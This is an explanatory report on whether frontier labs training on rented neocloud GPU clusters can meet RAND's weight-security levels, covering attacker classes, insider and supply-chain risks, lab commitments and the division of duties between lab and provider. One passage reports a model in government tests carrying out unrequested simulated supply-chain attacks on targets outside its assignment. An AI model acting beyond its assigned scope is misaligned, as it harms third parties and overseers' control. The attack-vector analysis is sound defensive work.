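# Can Frontier AI Training on Rented GPU Clouds Meet High Security Levels for Model Weights?

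## What is a neocloud, and what do the five security levels measure?

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. Examples include CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Fluidstack. Their customers include frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. When a lab trains a model on a rented cluster, the resulting weights are on machines that another company owns, repairs and can physically access.

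RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND wrote the levels for labs, but a lab that rents GPUs controls only some of the required measures. The level it can reach also depends on how its provider handles staff, hardware, isolation, monitoring and buildings.

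### Why weights are worth stealing

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. They are the product of computing power, data and algorithmic work, all of which are expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens.

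Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model for anything the lab could, without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, whereas a stolen customer list only gives the thief information. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, likewise notes that anyone can run openly published weights on a local or rented machine, where misuse is harder to monitor. The lab also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

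Frontier model weights are easier to defend because of their size. They run to terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data, whereas an engineer can memorise the model's architecture. RAND also points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a lab can put them behind a narrow, copy-resistant interface. Training is harder to protect this way because the cluster has to hold the weights in its GPUs, change them at every step and periodically save checkpoints, which are complete copies from which the run can restart after a fault.

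None of this protects the techniques used to develop a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND companion report, covers those separately because a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal them.

### What the lab rents, and from whom

The word "neocloud" dates from about 2024, when the analyst firm SemiAnalysis began to use it. The firm's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) defines neoclouds as a new kind of cloud provider focused on GPU rental. It distinguishes them from hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out GPUs as one service among many, and from brokers, which own no GPUs. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* (Attwood, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a neocloud sells GPU computing but no traditional cloud services. In practice the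 distinction is not sharp, since CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, also sells storage and scheduling software.

A neocloud's basic unit is a server with eight GPUs, or a larger rack-sized system in newer generations. Patel and Nishball's example cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips contains 128 such servers, which cost about $270,000 each before any savings. Three networks connect the servers. The backend network carries traffic between GPUs during training. The frontend network connects the servers to the internet and to the storage that holds training data and checkpoints. The out-of-band management network reaches a small controller on each server that lets the operator reinstall the operating system and monitor temperatures, fans and power draw. These controllers and the network and software around them make up the provider's management plane.

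A provider has to keep maintaining a large cluster after renting it out, because large clusters break down often. *CoreWeave*, a SemiAnalysis review of that company by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Only 47 of these were planned upgrades, which leaves nearly eight unplanned stops a day. On a rented cluster, employees of the provider or of a firm it hired have to find the faulty part and replace the server with a working one.

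The neocloud often does not own the building. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes a business in three layers, with the owners of sites and power at the bottom, neoclouds in the middle and customers on top. Many of the site owners are former bitcoin miners, including TeraWulf, Cipher Digital, Hut 8 and Core Scientific. They own land with substations and a working grid connection, which is scarce.

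Behind one training run, then, stand at least five kinds of company:

- The lab writes the training code and owns the weights.
- The neocloud owns or finances the GPUs and runs the management plane.
- The site owner controls the building and its power supply.
- A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro assembles the machines, largely from other firms' parts.
- Contractors install, cable, repair and guard.

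Each of these companies has a different kind of access to the cluster. A server maker handles the machines before they reach the site, while a site owner may never log in to anything but controls who can enter. According to the CoreWeave review by Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave is one of the few neoclouds that has not added other companies' GPUs to its own capacity, so a lab renting elsewhere may have an additional company between itself and the hardware. The same review reports that all of CoreWeave's data-centre technicians are its own employees. That was true in 2025, but it may not be typical of the industry. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, warn that every new infrastructure vendor brings subcontractors that the customer needs to check.

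### Three hosting arrangements

How far the provider reaches into a run depends on what exactly the lab rents. Three arrangements cover most of the range.

In a managed cluster, the provider runs the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines. CoreWeave's version is SUNK, which combines Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. CoreWeave has rewritten parts of Slurm and connected SUNK to its own monitoring and provisioning tools. It steers all new customers who want Slurm to SUNK. A managed cluster is very convenient, because when a failed server interrupts a large run, the provider's scheduler can add a spare one to the job, which then restarts from its last checkpoint. But it also means that the provider's software starts and stops the lab's jobs.

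With dedicated bare metal, the lab gets whole physical servers without the provider's virtual machines and runs its own scheduler on them. CoreWeave also sells this option. Frontier labs seem to usually choose bare metal. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt write that these labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies (no user or machine gets access merely because it is already on the network) and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access. Their account is based on SemiAnalysis's testing and interviews across the industry, and does not describe any one lab's setup. Even with bare metal, the provider still needs a management plane to reinstall and repair the machines.

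At a single-lab site, the most dedicated arrangement, the provider supplies a building and its machines to one customer, and the lab runs everything above the hardware. This arrangement is also the one with the least public detail. The CoreWeave review mentions customers who rent an entire data centre as wholesale bare metal but does not name them. The nearest named case is OpenAI. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that some of the largest neoclouds were planning hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for it, which is capacity on the scale of whole sites, but they did not describe how control would be divided at any of them. Having a site to itself protects the lab from another tenant breaking in from the same network, but not from risks posed by people it gives access to. The review notes that such a tenant still hires and fires interns, consultants and partner companies, and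 still has to keep them apart on shared hardware.

Contracts rarely show which arrangement applies. OpenAI's three 2025 deals with CoreWeave were worth $22.4 billion in total. The CoreWeave review reports that they were for training, but not which CoreWeave products OpenAI uses.

### How much frontier capacity is rented

Rented GPU capacity is large and growing fast, but nobody seems to publish the most important figure, the share of frontier training that runs on it. By its own account, CoreWeave (2026) had more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September 2026, double the amount at the start of the year, and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. It also reported a backlog of signed business of about $132.5 billion, which includes estimates of future revenue. These figures cover only one provider, and its customers range from OpenAI to the trading firm Jane Street, so they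 don't measure how much frontier training runs on rented machines.

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds, and put the past year's deals at hundreds of billions of dollars. Several of these companies also run enormous data centres of their own. Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft was already spending about $200 million a month with neoclouds in 2024, and expected neoclouds to grow to more than a third of all GPU demand. Labs have also begun to rent from each other. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic announced a deal in May 2026 to lease computing capacity from its competitor xAI for tens of billions of dollars.

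Providers also have limited money to spend on security that customers haven't asked for. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave made $207 million in operating income but owed $846 million in net interest. A company in that position will probably want its customers to pay for guards, vetting and special hardware.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access available to an operation. It then collected 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-in. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

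Experts next scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on the vector it protects against. RAND adjusted these assignments after further consultation, since some defences only make sense together and any single one may fail.

This relies mostly on the interviews. RAND's breakdown lists 32 experts (its conclusion gives 31): six national security officials, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The list has no separate category for cloud and data-centre operators, though some of the industry experts may have had experience in that field.

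The table gives the classes and levels in short form. The wording of the classes follows RAND's full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Attacker class | What the operation can draw on | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise works for several days with up to $1,000. | SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
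| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional works for several weeks with up to $10,000 and personal attack tools. | SL2: the system can likely thwart most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals work for several months with up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources uses access to the organisation. | SL3: the system can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. |
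| OC4, standard operations of leading state actors | A hundred specialists work for a year with up to $10 million and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications. | SL4: the system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, work for years with up to $1 billion. | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most of these operations. |

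The steps between levels are uneven. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so OC4 is not an exotic threat. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a state cares about most.

OC3 is unusual because it combines organised criminals and disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because defending against each costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. RAND's typical insider works for the lab, for instance as a senior researcher, but a neocloud's repair technician works for another company and may still handle an open server with the weights on it. RAND's list of attack vectors covers such people mainly under supply chain attacks, as part of the services an organisation uses or as vendors with access to information. A lab that rents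 its GPUs would be safer counting them as insiders too.

### What a level can and cannot certify

A security level is an informed guess about whether a system would stop certain attacks. RAND defines the levels up to SL4 by the attacks a system "can likely thwart", and SL5 by those it could plausibly be claimed to thwart. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it set up no audit or certificate. A lab or neocloud that announces it has reached SL3 is therefore giving its own interpretation of an expert checklist.

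The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A claim about SL2 therefore has much stronger expert support than a claim about SL4, whichever data centre it concerns.

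Two features of the scale matter especially for rented clusters: the levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because attackers can reach the same weights by independent routes. A lab's excellent software security does little to protect the weights if a contractor can walk out with a storage drive that holds a readable checkpoint.

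RAND nonetheless addressed its measures to AI organisations. At SL1, its only physical security measure is to use cloud providers' data centres. By SL4, it expects that labs may have to change how data centres are set up, which a tenant cannot do alone. A lab that rents has to write such measures into its contract with the neocloud, and the neocloud has to pass some of them on to a site owner and contractors with whom the lab may have no contract.

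## Which attackers matter, and which of them do labs promise to stop?

A contract between a lab and a neocloud has to assume a particular kind of attacker, because defences that stop a burglar will not stop an intelligence service. For frontier weights, the attackers that matter most are criminal groups and insiders (OC3) and states (OC4 and OC5). RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a range from ten people with $1 million at OC3 to a thousand people with $1 billion at OC5. For comparison, RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its entire cyber programme.

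The classes also differ in the access they start with. An outside OC3 group has no foothold in the target, whereas a state running an OC5 operation can use access it has built up over decades.

States have a growing reason to spend that much. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect SL5 to matter most at a lab that has nearly automated its own research, because whoever has such a model can use it to build better ones. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving security staff from labs, government and data-centre companies. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) says that a state whose own models had caught up would still gain from sabotaging a rival's.

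### RAND's odds for attacks through a provider

RAND's experts used scores from 1 to 5 to rate a single operation's chance of success. The table shows these chances for the attack vectors that could run through a neocloud, a site owner or their suppliers.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing someone or winning their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
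| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Evading physical access controls | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Breaking physical hardware protection | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Compromising services or equipment that the organisation uses | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Using vendors with access to information | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day (a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed) | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
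| Having zero-days available at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |

Bribery stands out because a criminal group is about as likely to succeed at it as an ordinary state operation, so a provider can't dismiss it as a problem only for people who handle state secrets. States are more likely than criminal groups to succeed when an attack takes patience or physical presence, such as placing a spy on the staff.

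These are the odds that an attack brings the attacker one useful step closer, not the odds of losing the weights. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and it scored each class of attacker by its most capable member. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 60–80% chance of success, it would succeed only 22–51% of the time. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds, though. Three independent tries at something with a 40–60% chance would succeed at least once in 78–94% of cases, and a leading cyber nation can make far more than three.

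The estimates are weakest for the attack vectors that matter most to a tenant. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary software attacks and stolen credentials. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and recruiting people, though most were concerned about insiders.

### Two intrusions that came through a provider

Cloud Hopper was a Chinese espionage campaign against managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. PwC and BAE Systems described it in *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017). The group behind it, known as APT10, emailed malware to the providers' staff, collected administrators' passwords and used the providers' connections to enter customers' networks. It then moved the customers' files to the providers' networks and sent them out from there.

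Reuters reported in *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (2019) that APT10 had broken into eight large technology service providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM. When the US Justice Department charged two alleged members of the group in December 2018, it linked them to a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security and described victims in at least 12 countries among the clients of a single provider. Nobody has published a full count of the customers the group reached.

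PwC and BAE Systems pieced the campaign together while helping its victims, starting in late 2016. That was about two years after the campaign began, according to the US charges. Reuters reported that some providers withheld information from hacked customers because they feared legal liability and bad publicity. A lab would want its contract to forbid its provider from withholding such information.

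In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, described how attackers used a stolen key to break into Microsoft's email service. The attackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that the board linked to China, had a 2016 key for signing the login tokens of consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with this key also opened business and government mailboxes. The group reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

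The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its own staff had written, and told Microsoft. The alert depended on detailed mailbox logs that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence at the time. When the board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

In both cases, customers could do little to keep the attackers out, because the attackers had the provider's authority, through an administrator's login at the service providers and the signing key at Microsoft. A neocloud's management plane has similar authority over a tenant's servers, although how much depends on the hosting arrangement. The State Department's experience also suggests that a tenant should insist on receiving the provider's logs, since the tenant may notice something the provider missed.

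The comparison is limited because emails and documents are tiny next to terabytes of weights, and neither group attacked a rented GPU cluster. But public cases probably understate the danger. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Can criminals now do what only states could?

RAND's attacker classes depend largely on how many skilled people an operation can employ, and AI agents can now do some of those people's work. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking challenges, and they almost never solved the harder ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes retesting the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Given prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, it solved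 each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, though a person occasionally had to deal with a stalled process.

Hacking challenges are puzzles with a known solution, so they are weak evidence about defended networks. Real attacks are better evidence. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had let AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against targets that included technology companies and government agencies. The campaign showed that AI can save a state labour, but it doesn't prove that criminals using AI can match a state. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) makes the broader claim that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Anthropic can see how attackers use its models, but only when it catches them.

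Tests of the newest models support this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so they don't show how often Astra would succeed against a live network with defenders watching. They are still relevant because an attacker who reached a lab through its neocloud would also be compromising a supplier.

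*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) names Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved this level for a model that could, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. This is close to RAND's "zero-days at scale", which had an estimated chance of success of 20–40% for OC3 and 60–80% for OC4. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a serious attack no longer requires a team of people.

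There is also good evidence that the classes remain distinct. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, whose safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work. OpenAI also makes the public version of Astra refuse advanced cyber requests. A criminal group may therefore have to use weaker models, at least until someone steals or publishes a strong one.

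GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck for the most damaging worms. These exploits spread without any action by a user, give the attacker high privileges and work against widely used software. According to the report, AI could enable moderately skilled attackers to develop them. The report's survey of experts and forecasters predates Anthropic's release of Mythos. GovAI's model concerns worms that destroy data, but the same kind of exploit would help an attacker trying to get from a neocloud's office network into its management plane.

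RAND's scores also suggest which attack capabilities AI cannot easily supply. Six attack vectors score two points higher for OC4 attackers than for OC3 attackers. AI could plausibly help with two of them, obtaining zero-days at scale and finding less secure copies of the weights. The other four require people on the ground, state power or a lot of patience: wiretapping, evading physical access controls, placing a spy as a job candidate and putting pressure on a whole organisation.

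A neocloud that wants to stop OC3 groups should now probably expect them to find and exploit software flaws at roughly the pace RAND expected of states, but it has less reason to expect them to tap its fibre or plant a technician. RAND assumed that insiders had good access but limited technical means. An AI agent can supply some of the skills they lack, so a disgruntled repair technician with a capable agent is a more serious opponent than RAND's experts had in mind in 2024.

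### What the labs promise

Anthropic has published the most detail about which attackers it has in mind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the security goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company adds that it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

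Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop "most" attackers, but this excludes many of those in this section. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic counted criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. It included state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that develop a new chain of attacks specifically to reach Anthropic's weights, and most OC4 attacks and all OC5 attacks would involve such a chain.

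The same May 2025 version also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company argued that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than from theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to change the overall risk much.

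Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. On a rented cluster, that could include a neocloud administrator with rights over the lab's servers. It is less clear whether it includes a technician who can open a server but has no authorised access to its data. If both count, the ASL-3 standard excludes much of the risk that renting adds.

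People at outside companies sometimes exceed their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip, and closed the route that day. The contractors took no weights, and their employers were not cloud providers.

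Anthropic mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It thinks security roughly in line with SL4 would probably be necessary once models could replace the scarce experts needed for novel biological or chemical weapons, or could fully automate AI research, but it says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. For automated research, it also recommends that even employees and contractors with the highest access be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe.

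Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule for training on other companies' machines. The closest provision has a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic's non-binding 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls includes regular audits of its cloud settings and the use of vetted manufacturers for employees' computers. The list has no equivalent check on the suppliers of training servers or the staff of a cloud provider.

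This may be starting to change. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to its goals, saying that both matter more as its own data centres and bare-metal deployments grow. It aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on its wider security list by July 2027. The details aren't public, so we can't tell what a neocloud would have to do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "no hard commitments".

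In May 2026, Anthropic said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one of the strongest defences, would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was planning to run some models in isolated environments. But it had mostly tested how much this would reduce productivity, and had not focused on equally strong physical security.

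OpenAI's commitments give a provider less to act on. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, commits to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that significantly raise the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo led the RAND report that introduced the security levels and is arguing for a national programme to reach SL5, so he is not a neutral assessor. On his reading, the framework has no security benchmark that would show which attackers are in scope or that OpenAI could pass on to the owner of a rented cluster. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that the company planned to revise its rules.

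Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. According to Nevo, version 2.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, planned to reach SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states. The framework recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could automate AI research. It has no separate terms for rented computing, which matters less for Google than for its competitors because Google has so many data centres of its own.

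Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, names no security level or class of attacker and sets no terms for cloud providers. For models that reach its critical risk threshold, Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and to prevent hacking or theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could use the commercial condition to justify omitting many protections on a rented cluster, where retrofitting a building or replacing a contractor may be possible but very expensive.

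### What the law requires

Legal duties cover more developers, but they largely let those developers decide how much security to provide. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It makes no exception for rented infrastructure.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, requires developers that sign it to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outside groups, insiders and any other attackers the developers expect. The code's measures include a register of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights, and background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights. These checks could cover a neocloud's technicians, depending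 on how a lab interprets "contractors". The code does not require SL3 or any other RAND level, and it lets developers use other measures that achieve the same goals.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. The code covers insiders, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's security standard because that standard excludes sophisticated insiders, unless the company has set itself a broader goal for EU purposes.

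California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set computing threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers a neocloud's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the law sets no minimum level of protection and places no duty on the neocloud. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

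### Where the labs stand now

No frontier lab has published an independent assessment that places it on RAND's scale. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were still at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and works with the labs' security staff, so she is well placed to judge, but she presented no measurements and was arguing for more investment in security.

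Her estimate is also well over a year old. The labs have probably improved since then, but AI-assisted attackers have too. And she rated the labs, not their cloud providers. A lab with SL3 security in its own offices and software could still be training at SL2 or below if its provider's security is weaker.

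## What does each level require, and which parts can only the provider supply?

A lab that rents its cluster depends on other companies for some of RAND's measures, and those companies do a larger share of the work at each higher level.

### What each level adds

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. The lab keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them, and makes employees log in with physical security keys. It records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the lab considers the system secure. The data centre needs guards and a record of visitors. According to RAND, any standard cloud provider's data centre meets the guarding requirement. RAND probably meant companies like Amazon and Microsoft, so a lab that rents from a neocloud should check the guards for itself.

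SL3 is the first level that ordinary cloud service does not satisfy. The machines that hold the weights must not run anything less secure, and RAND excludes machines shared with other organisations. The cloud network must also be reserved for sensitive data. Every path from a public area to the servers needs at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must search the premises for intruders about every hour, and someone must search for unauthorised devices about once a month. The guards must work for the organisation itself or for a high-end security firm, so a neocloud can't rely on guards employed by its landlord.

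The SL3 software measures limit what even authorised people can do. Nobody gets direct read access to the weights over an ordinary connection. Researchers use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code in an environment that lets very little data out, or work on an isolated network. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. It admits that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, would break these rules. Its experts disagreed about the numbers. Some wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

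Two further SL3 rules directly affect renting. The first bars third-party services from having access to the weights. The second requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab. Read strictly, the first rule means that a neocloud must be unable to read the weights, however good its security is. A lab that can't achieve this could rely on the second rule alone and hold the neocloud to the lab's own security standard, but this would depart from RAND's list.

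At SL4, the weights stay inside a protected, physically separate setup with a few tightly controlled connections. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't provide this, though "a more boutique service" might. At a minimum, the lab's hardware needs its own room. Guards and electronic systems together must prevent any one or two people from entering without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. The lab needs a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level hacking groups.

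SL4 also bans third parties from the protected setup, and RAND does not explain how this would work on a rented cluster. The setup can be as small as one device or as large as a data centre. Since a large training run spreads the weights over thousands of GPUs, the setup has to include the whole cluster, where the neocloud's repair technicians work. A lab could send its own technicians instead, or it could vet and supervise the neocloud's technicians as if they were its own employees. The second option is easier to arrange but relies on a loose reading of the rule.

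At SL5, RAND expects training to run on a completely isolated network. Several armed guards protect the site, nobody touches the system alone, and inspectors check every device about once a week for problems such as drill holes and replaced cables. Software comes from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source, and hardware suppliers need similarly strong recommendations. Protection has to match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

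SL5 also puts security above uptime. Nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A neocloud normally sells working GPU hours, so its contract would have to excuse the longer outages this rule causes.

### Who has to do what

RAND doesn't say which company should carry out each measure. The table sorts the main measures by who controls what has to change, assuming that a lab rents bare metal from a neocloud whose servers are in another company's building.

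| Level | The lab can do alone | Only the provider or site owner can do | They must do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Encrypt stored weights and manage the keys; require physical security keys; run a bug bounty | Guard the data centre; restrict and record visitors | Install security updates within 21 days, including firmware; review the provider's security; log access to the weights |
| SL3 | Limit who can use or copy the weights; require two people to approve sensitive code; screen its own staff | Reserve machines and networks for the lab; put two barriers on every path to the servers; allow regular searches | Choose guards who don't work for the building's owner; buy hardware from reviewed suppliers; test the building by trying to break in |
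| SL4 | Expand its security team; delay and review changes to code that handles weights; vet its own investors | Provide a separate room; control every entrance with guards and electronic systems; keep personal devices out | Audit the code inside servers and GPUs; limit outbound data in hardware; set up confidential computing; test whether weights can get out |
| SL5 | Search for unknown flaws in its software; protect key employees; restrict its software sources | Post armed guards; supervise everyone on site; build to the standard for top-secret intelligence | Isolate the training network; inspect devices weekly; use only highly trusted hardware suppliers; accept outages rather than break security rules |

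The requirements in the lab's column depend partly on the provider. A lab can limit its own staff to a narrow interface, but a neocloud administrator who controls the underlying server can bypass it. The limit on how many people can copy the weights also depends on the provider. If a lab authorised only 20 of its own people, but 30 of the provider's employees could read a server's memory, 50 people could copy the weights.

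Security updates are an example of how requirements in the shared column can fail. At SL3, RAND requires critical security updates to be installed on production systems within seven days, including updates to firmware, the software built into hardware. The lab can update its own operating system in that time. But the provider usually controls the firmware on the management controllers, and may not want to interrupt a training run to update it. The contract has to settle who can order the interruption and who pays for the lost time.

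RAND's SL3 and SL4 draw on existing standards, which a lab can name in a contract more easily than it can write its own. SL3 includes the measures that US government contractors follow for sensitive unclassified information (NIST SP 800-171), and SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High. Meeting these standards covers only part of each level, because neither deals with a provider's ability to read a customer's weights during training.

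### How the division changes with the hosting arrangement

The next table shows who would probably be responsible for some of these measures under each arrangement. Contracts can change the answers.

| Measure | Managed cluster | Dedicated bare metal | Single-lab site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the operating system and scheduler | Provider | Lab | Lab |
| Update firmware and management controllers | Provider | Provider, on a schedule agreed with the lab | Both |
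| Keep other customers away from the machines | Provider | Provider | Nobody, as there are no other customers |
| Choose and supervise the guards | Provider or site owner | Provider or site owner | Both, and the lab could hire its own firm |
| Repair broken servers | Provider | Provider | Provider, or the lab's own technicians |
| Strengthen walls, doors and power systems | Site owner | Site owner | Site owner, at the lab's request |

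Moving from a managed cluster to bare metal mostly gives the lab more control over software. This helps with SL3 but does little for the guarding and separation that SL4 requires.

A single-lab site helps more with those physical measures. For example, the lab can ban phones throughout the building without affecting anyone else's engineers, and it may be rich enough to persuade the site owner to add a second barrier. It can also bring in its own repair staff, which is probably the simplest way to comply with RAND's ban on third parties. But the lab has to pay for all the guards and inspections itself, whereas tenants of a shared building could split the cost.

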